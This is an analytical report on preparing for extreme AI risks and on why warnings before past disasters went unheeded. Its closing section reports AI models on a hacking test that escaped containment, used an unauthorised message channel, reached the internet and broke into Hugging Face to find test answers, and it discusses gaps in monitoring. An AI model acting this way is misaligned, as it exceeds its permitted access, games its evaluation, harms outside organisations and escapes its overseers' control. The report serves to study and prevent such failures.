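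The figure of 12 depends heavily on what the researchers counted as necessary, and someone worried about loss of control may be quick to decide that nothing could replace a given power. A sceptical rater should have to describe what officials would try without that power. For example, if a provider would voluntarily cut off the model after a phone call from the security services, the legal power is useful but not necessary.

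Mengesha and colleagues compared their library of scenarios with the five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030* and found that every scenario could happen in at least two of them, but most fitted the extreme "Take-Off" future better than "Slow Burn". A team that expected slower progress would probably have chosen different scenarios and might have produced a different list.

The ratings are also based on a hypothetical, generally competent government, so each country would have to check which capabilities it already has. A full exercise would be a lot of work because several experts would have to rate each of the 1,820 pairings of a capability with a scenario.

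### Writing and rehearsing a response

Officials need to know whom to contact first in an emergency, which a list of AI capabilities doesn't tell them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) presents scenarios involving a loss of control, the theft of a powerful model and a biological weapon, and examines how the US federal government would detect and respond to each.

In one loss-of-control scenario, a company has a model that makes its AI research ten times faster. Tests suggest the model may soon be able to deceive its overseers and break out of the company's network. The company uses the model anyway because it fears a less careful rival will build something similar. Some employees are alarmed, but they don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

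Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline with staff trained to recognise an AI emergency, and regular government interviews with AI companies' employees. They also recommend federal auditors inside the companies, a dedicated emergency unit, written plans that state what would activate them, and regular drills. They noted in 2024 that the National Preparedness Report, a federal review of US readiness for disasters, did not mention AI-related risks.

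American planning has progressed since then. Mengesha and colleagues cite the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan as an example of governments updating their incident-response plans. In October 2025, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND argued for planning the response to a loss of control and published an outline to help governments start. Mengesha and colleagues consider that work in-depth but note that it covers only one class of threat.

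A detailed plan for one threat can still be useful for others. If a plan names an official who can reach every large cloud provider at night, that official could make the same calls after the theft of a model. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that officials responding to the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19 built the networks they needed only after each crisis had begun. An escaped model might give officials much less time to build them.

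New laws will make the lack of a prepared official more obvious. The EU has required companies to report serious AI incidents since August 2026. California has had reporting rules since January 2026, and New York's begin in January 2027. These laws depend on whoever receives a report being able to work out what happened and contain it. If that person can't, the report will only document the disaster while it continues.

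In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's powers over AI. They include a legal right of access to models, compulsory incident reporting, enforceable containment during training, and a "power to stop". The committee wrote the report after AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. A tester who followed the escaped model from one organisation to the next would find some of the same gaps.

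Even after passing a law, a government would need a drill to find out whether officials could use it quickly enough. Britain's recent pandemic exercise, Pegasus, offers a suitable format. It ran over three main days and involved central departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and local emergency services. In an AI version, the organisers could announce on the second day that a copy of the model exists abroad, and see whether any participant has a contact there.

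Financial regulators could also adapt a stress test they already run. In the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario, unemployment rises while share prices fall, but an AI shock might not follow that pattern. If companies rapidly replaced workers with AI, unemployment could reach 10% while share prices rose, so a bank might lose money on mortgages but make money on its investments. Another scenario could be a cyberattack that stops payments for three days, which could leave a bank short of cash even though its capital was sound. The European test missed this kind of weakness at Dexia.

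### When likelihood should decide

The table compares the main approaches.

| Approach | What officials ask | What they get | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Risk Assessment | How likely and how harmful is each risk? | A ranking | Sudden AI disasters, because AI counts as chronic |
| National Capabilities Assessment | Could the government cope with the worst cases it plans for? | Weaknesses in 23 capabilities | Powers that only an AI scenario would require |
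| Capability-based planning | What would a government need across many AI scenarios? | A list of powers and capabilities to build | How much to spend on each |
| Response plan and drill | Who does what, and how quickly? | A rehearsed response | Threats unlike the one rehearsed |

Governments can't afford to ignore likelihood when they prepare for extreme scenarios. In a House of Lords debate, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), the astronomer Lord Rees argued for a more rigorous assessment of which scenarios are most probable, because resources are limited. He also thought a two-year horizon was too short for threats that grow every year, such as engineered pandemics and huge cyberattacks, and suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead. A person can want better rankings of risks and also think the current ones leave out too much.

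The Lords report of 2021 puts more emphasis on general preparedness. PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks* summarises the report's central recommendation as moving away from trying to forecast individual risks. That is good advice for emergency communications, which help in almost any disaster, but it is less useful to a minister choosing between flood barriers and a vaccine factory.

The more a measure costs, the more the decision to fund it depends on how likely the disaster is. Suppose that putting one department in charge of AI emergencies costs £200,000, that a reserve of secure computers for essential services costs £500 million, and that each would avert £10 billion of damage if humans lost control of an AI system. The first is worth funding if the chance of that disaster is above 0.002%, and the second only if it is above 5%. Almost everyone who takes the risk seriously should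 therefore support the first. Deciding on the second requires a forecast, and on current estimates the money might well be better spent on flood barriers.

The same arithmetic partly supports setting a minimum likelihood. At a 1 in 100,000 chance, averting £10 billion of damage is worth only £100,000, which won't buy much. But averting £1 trillion of damage would be worth £10 million, so a single minimum for all risks is too high for the worst ones. A government could lower the minimum as the possible damage rises.

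Mengesha and colleagues suggest two measures that need hardly any extra money. A government can choose a lead institution for each type of AI crisis, and it can check which officials already have working relationships with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. Giving officials the power to switch off models would cost little to put into law, but using it could be expensive, and companies may invest elsewhere if they think officials will use it carelessly. Parliament could reduce these costs by limiting each order to 72 hours unless a judge extends it.

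Britain could also add loss of control of AI to its risk register before experts agree on how likely it is. The 2021 Lords report says that each entry in the classified assessment already describes its uncertainty. The entry for loss of control might give a likelihood over five years of anywhere from 0.02% to 5%. That range would be too wide to rank the risk precisely against a flood, but a department would still have to write a plan for it.

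## Have decision-makers dismissed extreme scenarios before past disasters?

Listing a risk on a register doesn't guarantee that anyone will prepare for it. Pandemic influenza had topped Britain's register for more than a decade when COVID-19 arrived, and the country was still badly prepared for a pandemic.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Fukushima nuclear accident, Hurricane Katrina and COVID-19, some decision-makers thought the scenario far-fetched. Others thought it could happen but still failed to prepare, because the money ran out, nobody was responsible for preparing, or they had rehearsed a different disaster. People who argue for worst-case planning often say that decision-makers ignored past disasters because they thought them too unlikely, which is only partly true of these four cases.

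### Banks before 2008

British banks ran stress tests before the financial crisis, but the tests were mild. In a February 2009 speech, *Why banks failed the stress test*, Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, put part of the blame on "disaster myopia", or short memory. The more time has passed since the last disaster, the less likely people think another one is, and once the chance seems low enough, they treat it as zero.

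Banks had built many of their risk models on data from the calm decade before the crisis. Regulators relied on recent history too. They required banks to test a once-in-25-years shock, and in the 25 years up to 2007, the economy shrank by 1.4% in its worst year. In records going back to 1857, a once-in-25-years shock is a fall of 3.8%. A bank that relied on the recent record would have tested a recession less than half as deep as the long record suggests.

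Haldane's other main explanation is poor incentives. A few years before the crisis, officials asked a group of banks which shocks they routinely tested, and found that the shocks were very modest. When the officials asked why, one banker said that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management, because in a shock that bad, staff would lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway.

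These explanations call for different remedies. Suppose a manager knows that a severe crisis has a 4% chance each year. Preparing for it would cut his bonus by £50,000 in every ordinary year, and in a crisis he would lose the whole bonus whether he had prepared or not. Preparing therefore costs him an average of £48,000 a year. A longer run of data might help a manager who has forgotten past crises, but it wouldn't give this manager a reason to prepare, because he already knows the risk.

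The banker's remark is only one person's view, which Haldane repeated after the crisis. But Haldane also said that when officials later gave banks a severe recession scenario to test, some replied that the work would take months, because they ran such exercises only once a year for the regulator. Short memory can't explain the delay, since the officials had supplied the scenario. Haldane concluded that banks were using stress tests to manage their regulators rather than their risks. A third problem, he said, was that no bank could see how losses elsewhere in the financial system would spread to it.

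Cohen and Giles (2009) report in *Northern Rock risk revealed in 2004* that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority held secret "war games" in 2004 and identified the mortgage lender Northern Rock as a danger to the banking system. The lender collapsed in September 2007.

### TEPCO's tsunami estimate

In 2008, staff at Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, calculated the effects of an earthquake off Fukushima like one that struck further north in 1896. They found that a tsunami of nearly 16 metres could threaten the plant, according to Japan Press Weekly's *TEPCO was aware of a possible large tsunami in Fukushima* (2011). The tsunami of March 2011 reached about 14 to 15 metres around most of the main buildings and left them standing in four to five metres of water, according to TEPCO's *Result of the investigation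 on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*.

Senior executives had seen the 2008 estimate, including Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the division responsible for siting nuclear plants, according to press reports in *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011). After the accident, another TEPCO official, Junichi Matsumoto, called the estimate the result of "an extreme simulation" and said the company had judged that it didn't need to change its facilities. A spokesman gave a more technical reason in Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, saying the calculation had assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". A wave source model describes the sea-floor movement that starts a tsunami. There was none for the trench off Fukushima, because no such tsunami was known to have started there.

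Of the four cases, this one comes closest to dismissing a scenario as improbable. However, TEPCO's stated objection was that the scenario was unproven, and it responded with more research. It asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to consider the evidence and searched for sediment from the Jogan tsunami, which struck northeastern Japan in the ninth century. It found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture, which gave it some reason to doubt the highest estimates. But in June 2009, the tsunami expert Yukinobu Okamura had told a regulatory panel that it was unacceptable to leave Jogan out of its discussions. TEPCO briefed the regulator on its tsunami estimates in a 30- or 40-minute meeting on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

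Without waiting for the research, TEPCO's engineers could have assumed that the backup power had failed and asked how to keep the reactors cool, as European operators had to do after the accident. Some protection, such as a spare generator on higher ground, might have been worth buying long before the geologists agreed.

TEPCO gave both explanations when it had a strong interest in making its inaction look reasonable. It did not mention the cost of a sea wall in either, but it would have had little reason to bring that up.

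### Hurricane Pam

Emergency planners in Louisiana already knew that a hurricane could flood New Orleans. Eric Tolbert, a former head of response at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), told Senate investigators that the risk was "uniformly known" in his profession. His account appears in *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006).

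In September 1998 Hurricane Georges headed for Louisiana and turned away at the last moment. State officials began work on a plan the next year and asked FEMA for money in August 2000, but FEMA did not respond at the time. A new FEMA director took an interest in 2001, and the agency paid a contractor $97,000 to study the problem. The work then stalled repeatedly because of budget trouble, the transfer of staff to homeland security and arguments over its scope. In March 2004 FEMA approved money for an exercise and required the planners to spend it by the end of September.

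That July, more than 300 people from federal, state and local bodies spent eight days working through an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, it flooded the city, killed 67,000 people and left at least 200,000 needing evacuation afterwards. FEMA had judged the original proposal too expensive, so the planners had cut six topics, including evacuation before the storm. Witnesses defended that cut, saying that other studies and plans already covered evacuation. Senator Susan Collins complained that the cuts had also led planners to simulate a less severe storm, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006).

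Planners postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel. At a transport meeting in late July 2005, they reported that their plans for moving people by bus were less than 10% complete. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a hurricane arrived, but no level of government arranged them. Katrina struck a month later, and more than 1,500 people died.

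The exercise still did some good. During Katrina, rescuers used a method from the draft plans, in which one team moved people to dry ground and another would take them on to a medical centre. The first step worked, but for days many of those rescued had no transport onward and waited without food or water.

A better forecast would have made little difference here. If the postponed session would have averted $100 million of harm in a catastrophic hurricane, it was worth $15,000 as long as the chance of such a hurricane was above 0.015%. Nobody involved seems to have thought the chance was that low. CNN reported that a House committee called Katrina "a failure of initiative", in contrast to the failure of imagination before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

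According to Tolbert, FEMA's director Michael Brown was "obsessed with catastrophic events" after visiting Asia following the December 2004 tsunami, and began to support spending on such plans. The tsunami had made a catastrophe easier to imagine without making a hurricane in New Orleans any more likely.

### British pandemic exercises

Before COVID-19, British officials planned for an influenza pandemic that would kill 750,000 people or more, and for an outbreak of a new infectious disease, modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, that would kill about 200. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19, criticises the lack of a scenario for a pandemic caused by a new virus other than influenza. An expert committee had considered an outbreak the size of SARS likely, but warned that it couldn't estimate the chance or effects of anything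 larger. The health department still based its new-disease scenario only on SARS.

In February 2016, officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, in Exercise Alice. The imagined outbreak grew from three patients to 50 cases with up to 650 contacts. Participants asked about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its own MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department was supposed to assign each action to someone but never did. It partly carried out some of them, but not the briefing paper or the planning for quarantine. Staff had also begun to study quarantine in East Asia, but the department paused that work in a "workload prioritisation exercise".

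Eight months after Alice, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the seventh week, so nobody practised stopping the virus early. The exercise showed that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. Ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017 without mentioning this conclusion. They set up a board to improve readiness, but it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Eight of the 22 recommendations were still incomplete in Scotland when COVID-19 arrived, according to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*.

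Some witnesses told the UK COVID-19 Inquiry that the pandemic was a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, rejects this because SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause deadly outbreaks. The World Health Organization had listed both as urgent research priorities in 2017, and in 2018 it added "Disease X" to stand for an unknown disease.

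When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his briefing papers described pandemic influenza as the government's highest risk, with a 3% chance each year, so officials had not dismissed pandemics in general as improbable. But judgements of likelihood still affected their planning. Officials included a scenario only if they judged it likely enough, and they planned for a new disease at the scale their experts had called likely.

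The officials had a reasonable argument about resources. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, told the inquiry that her staff couldn't have prepared several scenarios for each risk. Hallett accepts that influenza was and still is the greatest pandemic risk. But one person could have written the paper on South Korea in a few weeks.

### Sorting the reasons

The table sorts the recorded reasons for inaction into four kinds.

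| Disaster | Judged improbable | Too costly | Nobody's job | Wrong scenario rehearsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis | Partly, because of short memory | Yes, for managers who would lose bonuses | Partly: banks expected a government rescue | Yes: the shocks were too mild |
| Fukushima | Yes, or at least unproven | Not among TEPCO's stated reasons | Partly: TEPCO waited for outside engineers | No: the estimate was close |
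| Katrina | No | Yes, down to $15,000 for travel | Partly: nobody arranged the buses | Mostly no, but planners cut evacuation before the storm |
| COVID-19 | Not influenza, but in effect a large outbreak of anything else | Yes, in staff time | Yes: nobody received the actions from Alice | Yes |

Of these disasters, Fukushima is the clearest case of decision-makers dismissing an extreme scenario as improbable, and Katrina is the weakest. Some of the bankers dismissed the scenario as improbable, but the one who explained his colleagues' incentives did not. In Britain, decision-makers dismissed only the kind of disease that eventually came.

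None of these accounts describes anyone comparing the cost of preparing with the expected loss and deciding against it. FEMA lacked $15,000 in one particular budget, which is different from judging that the session was worth less than that. A more accurate probability would have helped someone making that comparison, but it would have made little difference to an official who had no money or no instructions.

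### How people treat small risks

Experiments can isolate the effect of probability better than an inquiry can, because researchers set the odds and tell participants what they are. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) describes laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One explanation was that people refuse to protect themselves against risks less likely than some threshold.

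In a later experiment with real money, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, asked people to bid for insurance against losing $4. The chance of the loss ranged from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%, where the expected loss was four cents but some people bid nothing and others bid far more. When the researchers raised the loss to $40 and kept the chance at 1%, bids were still split this way after 50 rounds.

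*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) found the same pattern with larger sums and very small probabilities. When the probability was vague, fewer people refused to pay anything, and the rest were willing to pay more. In those conditions, worry affected what people would pay much more than their estimates of the likelihood of loss did.

This evidence doesn't show that people in general ignore small risks. *Insurance decisions for low-probability losses* (Laury, McInnes and Swarthout, 2009) found that people bought more insurance when the loss was less likely. In a web experiment about hurricanes in *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events* (Kunreuther and Pauly), 63% of people made choices consistent with the standard economic theory of rational choice. If officials resemble these volunteers, a committee considering a 1% risk may include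 one member who wants to spend nothing and another who wants to spend ten times too much, and its decision could depend on which of them is the chair.

Restating the same risk over a longer period changes some people's choices. A 1% chance of a flood each year is a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰). *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) tested whether people act differently when they see the larger number.

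In the first study, 1,076 people each started with $95. In each of 15 rounds, they could either give up 45 cents or take a 1% chance of losing $45. Half saw the risk described as a 1% chance of a loss in one round, and the other half saw it described as a 26% chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds. In the first round, about 58% of the first group gave up the 45 cents, and the share was 11.7 percentage points higher in the second group.

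The second study presented the choice as flood insurance, and the difference rose to 15.2 points. In a study of people living in flood-prone areas, it was only 5.7 points, perhaps because about 72% of them bought insurance even when they saw only the yearly figure. The difference lasted through the 15 rounds. Only about one participant in 100 was chosen to play for the full stakes, though participants knew they might be.

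The experiment shows that many people's choices depend on how someone presents the risk. It doesn't show that people who took the gamble were making a mistake, because the certain loss of 45 cents was exactly 1% of $45. A planner could use the effect honestly by choosing the period that matters for the decision, such as the life of a sea wall, or abuse it by choosing 500 years to make any risk look alarming. Chaudhry and colleagues found that people respond less to the size of a probability when it covers a longer period, so this trick has limits.

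Hancock's briefing could have presented the 3% annual risk as a 26% chance over ten years, which might have caught a busy minister's attention. But he already knew that pandemic influenza was the government's highest risk, and he told the inquiry that hearing a board was working on it had reassured him. He also needed to know how much of the board's work was unfinished.

The volunteers in these experiments knew the odds and made their own decisions, whereas TEPCO's executives had no agreed probability and the managers at British banks expected other people to pay for their mistakes. The experiments support Haldane's account of disaster myopia, but because of these differences they can't show how much of the inaction it caused.

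### Warnings that came to nothing

After a disaster, people tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Investigators who know that water reached 14 metres will give more weight to an estimate of 16 metres than to a survey that found no sediment.

Documents written before a disaster partly avoid the problem of hindsight. A March 2004 email in FEMA's files describes the budget problems and other delays that had stalled the New Orleans plan. In an August 2017 letter, Hammond warned that the health department had committed too little staff and money to pandemic work. These documents are better evidence of why people failed to act than TEPCO's explanations after the accident, Haldane's recollection of a meeting, or the story of the missing $15,000, which comes from an interview after Katrina.

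Hindsight can also distort judgements of what officials should have spent. A single disaster can't prove that spending on preparation is vital, because a government also has to pay for protection against many disasters that never come. Hallett nevertheless writes that the cost of the pandemic "is proof that" money spent on preparing for emergencies is vital. Figures that officials had in 2018 support the same conclusion better. A 3% annual chance of 750,000 deaths is an expected loss of 22,500 lives a year, so if better plans would have prevented one death in ten, they would have saved an average of 2,250 lives a year.

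Inquiries also mostly examine disasters that happened, usually where the preparations failed. Suppose officials receive 1,000 credible warnings, act on 800 and dismiss 200, and 2% of each group come true. Sixteen disasters strike places that prepared for them and four strike places that didn't. If inquiries examine only those four, they will find that officials dismissed the warning every time, even though officials dismissed only one warning in five overall. The other 196 dismissed warnings come to nothing, and officials may have been right to dismiss some of them.

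TEPCO's 2008 calculation is famous because it was close to what happened. To judge the executives fairly, one would also want to know how many other alarming calculations they had received and how many of those proved wrong.

The 2009 swine flu pandemic was much less severe than people had feared. Most cases were fairly mild, and Britain didn't need much of its stockpile of vaccines and protective equipment. A review the following year called the response "proportionate and effective", but Hallett thinks the experience gave governments a false sense of security. Hurricane Georges had the opposite effect. It missed New Orleans but prompted the planning that led to the Hurricane Pam exercise. Two examples can't show which response is more common.

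### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start from a list of warnings instead of a list of disasters. Researchers could take every scenario in a government's risk assessment for a given year, or every recommendation from Britain's pandemic exercises between 2003 and 2018. They would then record who saw each one, how likely those people thought it was, what acting on it would have cost, who was responsible and what they did. As far as possible, they would use documents from the time, and the people classifying the reasons for each decision would not know which warnings had come true.

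Researchers would also need to judge each decision by what officials knew when they made it. Ignoring a warning could be sensible if the probability was below the break-even level and a mistake if it was above, whether or not the disaster came, so researchers wouldn't have to wait for disasters. If they followed 200 separate scenarios, each with a 1% chance a year, they could expect only about 19 to happen within ten years, but they could study the reasons for inaction in all 200 from the start.

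An experiment with real officials could test why they dismiss extreme scenarios. Each official would read about the same flood or epidemic and decide whether to pay for a safeguard. The researchers would randomly vary the stated annual probability (0.1% or 2%), the cost (£1 million or £50 million) and whether the description named a responsible department. If officials ignore disasters mostly because they seem improbable, changing the probability should affect their decisions more than naming a department does.

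Officials may make better decisions in hypothetical cases than they do with a real budget. To get stronger evidence, a government could take the recommendations from its next few exercises, assign a named owner and a deadline to a randomly chosen half, and handle the rest as usual. Two years later, it could count how many in each group it had completed.

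## Were warnings about AI dismissed as improbable?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. Two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't monitoring such tests properly, and staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in. The published accounts suggest three reasons why nobody stopped the models in time, and only one is that people misjudged how likely such an event was.

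### What OpenAI knew, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026). Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, took the June alert from a longer technical report that OpenAI also issued on 26 August. The employees' warning comes from The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (29 September 2026).

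| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the break-in | Two employees email executives that the company isn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests | Executives reply that testing must move quickly |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message channel, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continue |
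| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity, which staff trace to agents | On-call staff decide that the evaluation can go on |
| 5 July | Staff open a security incident after the agents cause an outage | They fix the weaknesses they know about and restart the tests |
| 11 July | The models break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI notices |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI system | OpenAI has not yet made the connection |
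| 19 to 21 July | An alert flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff begin stopping the tests, trace the attack to OpenAI's models and disclose it |

In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) summarises this as OpenAI seeing its models escape in late May and letting the evaluation run. This merges two events. OpenAI says the May signs appeared during its training runs. The decision to let an evaluation continue came a month later.

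Outsiders have checked only part of this. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes an independent investigation in which three researchers from METR and Redwood Research had six days to examine the work of about 1,200 agents, some 700 of which took part in the attack. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they could not examine the late-May signs. The list may also be incomplete. OpenAI's August timeline has the agents reaching Hugging Face in July, but *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported in September that agents had been probing it since May.

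The reasons for people's decisions are harder to find out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report includes essentially none of the reasoning of the company's employees. We know the on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, but not whether they thought the agents were harmless, feared delaying a colleague's work or doubted that they had the authority to stop the evaluation.

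### Why nobody stopped it

OpenAI had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran this on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the hacking tests. OpenAI admits this gap in its August account but doesn't explain it. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that "for AI, you should expect the unexpected." In Constantin's paraphrase, he explained the gap by saying that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

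Underestimating a model has much the same effect as dismissing an escape as improbable, because someone who thinks a model is too weak to escape will see no reason to pay for monitoring. Suppose a test uses $500,000 of computing, so that monitoring it at OpenAI's current 20% overhead costs $100,000, and suppose monitoring would avert $10 million of damage if the model escaped. Monitoring would then be worth the money if the chance of an escape were above 1%. If the real figures were anything like these, either OpenAI's staff thought the chance of an escape was very small or nobody did the calculation.

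OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may overstate how well the monitors it had in July would have performed, because it has since improved them using the investigation's findings. Staff did receive an alert from a different tool two weeks before the break-in, but they let the test continue.

The Times report gives a different reason. According to 凤凰网's account, the two employees worried that without proper monitoring OpenAI could not judge how advanced its models were or keep them secure. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could be released on time, and the employees say the company took no extra precautions. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but accepted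 that it needs to improve faster.

Marcus (2026) calls this greed in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The executives' answer is about the schedule, not probability. But anyone who refuses to delay a release for safety is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the expected damage is smaller than the cost of the delay. If a two-week delay would cost $100 million and avert $1 billion of damage, refusing it makes sense only if the chance of that damage is below 10%. The executives may have thought the damage was unlikely enough to justify refusing, or they may never have considered its probability.

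Deadlines also don't fully explain what happened, because the model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. They could still have mattered indirectly, since OpenAI was testing several models, and a company in a hurry is likely to set up all its tests the same way. OpenAI isn't the only company under this pressure. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. ChinaTalk's *Cyber apocalypse now*, an interview with the security specialist Joshua Saxe, describes a "grad student lab" security culture at companies racing to ship. Saxe runs an AI security company, so he has something to gain from this view, but he also spent four years working on security at Meta.

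The evidence is strongest for unclear responsibility, because OpenAI admits it. The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know that agents had set up a message channel, or understand why it mattered, although a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using it in May. They treated the outage as an ordinary security problem and restarted the tests. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Presumably these points were unclear to staff in June.

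OpenAI writes in its technical report of 26 August that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its shorter account of the same date it writes that they "should have", which implies more blame.

People outside OpenAI also had trouble getting warnings to the right person. In September, Patrick Wardle, a security researcher, reported a flaw that exposed ChatGPT users' conversations. He says the report sat in OpenAI's official system until he contacted friends at the company and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey. The flaw was in ordinary software, not in a model's behavior, but a company that needs personal contacts to act on one kind of warning will probably miss other kinds.

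OpenAI has acted on at least one warning. On 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, although this was after a break-in, when it is easier to cancel a release. Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers it dismissed soon after the announcement, write that they could raise concerns and disagree openly until their dismissal. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. According to Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, while they say it was punishing them for being outspoken. Their description of the earlier culture is hard to reconcile with the Times report, unless staff could speak freely but had little influence over the schedule.

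### Was it a failure of forecasting?

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, the research group Epoch AI argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the models' ability should not have surprised anyone, though it accepted that the exact incident would have been hard to predict. Several independent tests had already shown that the best models, with their safeguards off, could find unknown flaws in real software and use them to break into realistic systems. AISI, for example, had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved, could consistently take over a simulated company network, though an easier one than Zero Energy. Irregular had found that, during a test, the same model discovered new flaws in widely used software.

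A retrospective written the day after the event invites hindsight bias, but some of the evidence was published beforehand. The models were taking a test called ExploitGym, which consists of 898 tasks based on real software flaws. Willison (2026) points out in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the academics who designed the test published results on 11 May, two months before the break-in, and that OpenAI had helped to run it. GPT-5.4 solved 54 of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

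So a forecaster in June had good reason to expect that OpenAI's next model would be able to do this, but benchmark scores didn't show whether it would. As one clue, Epoch AI mentions that when AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task, the model tried to get into the system running the test. OpenAI also had a clue in its own ExploitGym results. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

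Someone could have combined these clues and still called an escape improbable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model under test has an 80% chance of being able to break into another company and a 5% chance of trying, and that the test environment has a 10% chance of failing to contain it. The chance of a break-in in any one test is then 0.4%. But a company that runs 50 such tests a year has an 18% chance of at least one break-in (1 − 0.996⁵⁰), if the tests are independent. The executive responsible for all 50 tests could not reasonably ignore the risk, although an engineer responsible for only one could.

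Before late May, OpenAI's failure was partly one of forecasting, because it did not apply sound public evidence about hacking ability to its own unreleased model. After its staff watched agents reach the internet in late May, the failure was mostly one of not acting, and a more accurate forecast would have made little difference. The people on call on 27 June needed to know what their colleagues had seen a month earlier, and they needed a rule for how to respond.

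### What a stress test would have asked

OpenAI says it had tested the environment meant to contain the models, but it seems to have done much less to prepare for a failure of containment. A stress test in April would have assumed that a model had already reached the internet during a hacking test. The table compares some questions the stress test might have raised with what happened.

| Question | What happened |
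|---|---|
| Who would notice? | Hugging Face did so before OpenAI, whose reasoning monitors were not running on the test |
| How long would it take? | OpenAI noticed unusual activity eight days after the break-in and traced it to Hugging Face on the ninth |
| Who would stop the test? | On-call staff considered it on 27 June and let the test continue |
| Would they know what other teams had seen? | The leaders handling the July incident did not grasp what the May team had seen |
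| What would the model do with an impossible task? | Many agents looked for the answers elsewhere |
| Who would warn the victim? | OpenAI did, but only after Hugging Face had announced the attack |

Most of these questions apply to any escape, though good questions are easier to write after the event. Fifteen months earlier, *AI 2027* had described a model that might hack into other servers and avoid detection. A team could have discussed the first four questions in an afternoon without delaying a release. It should also have tried the exercise at a weekend, since 27 June and 11 July were both Saturdays.

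The exercise alone might not have prevented the break-in. It would have shown that nobody was monitoring the hacking tests, which is roughly what the two employees had already told executives. If the release schedule was the real obstacle, executives could have set aside the exercise's findings as easily as they did the emails. The exercise would have needed to lead to a change, such as a rule that no hacking test starts until a named person is watching it and can stop it. OpenAI's rules since August and its September guidelines for training cover much of this.

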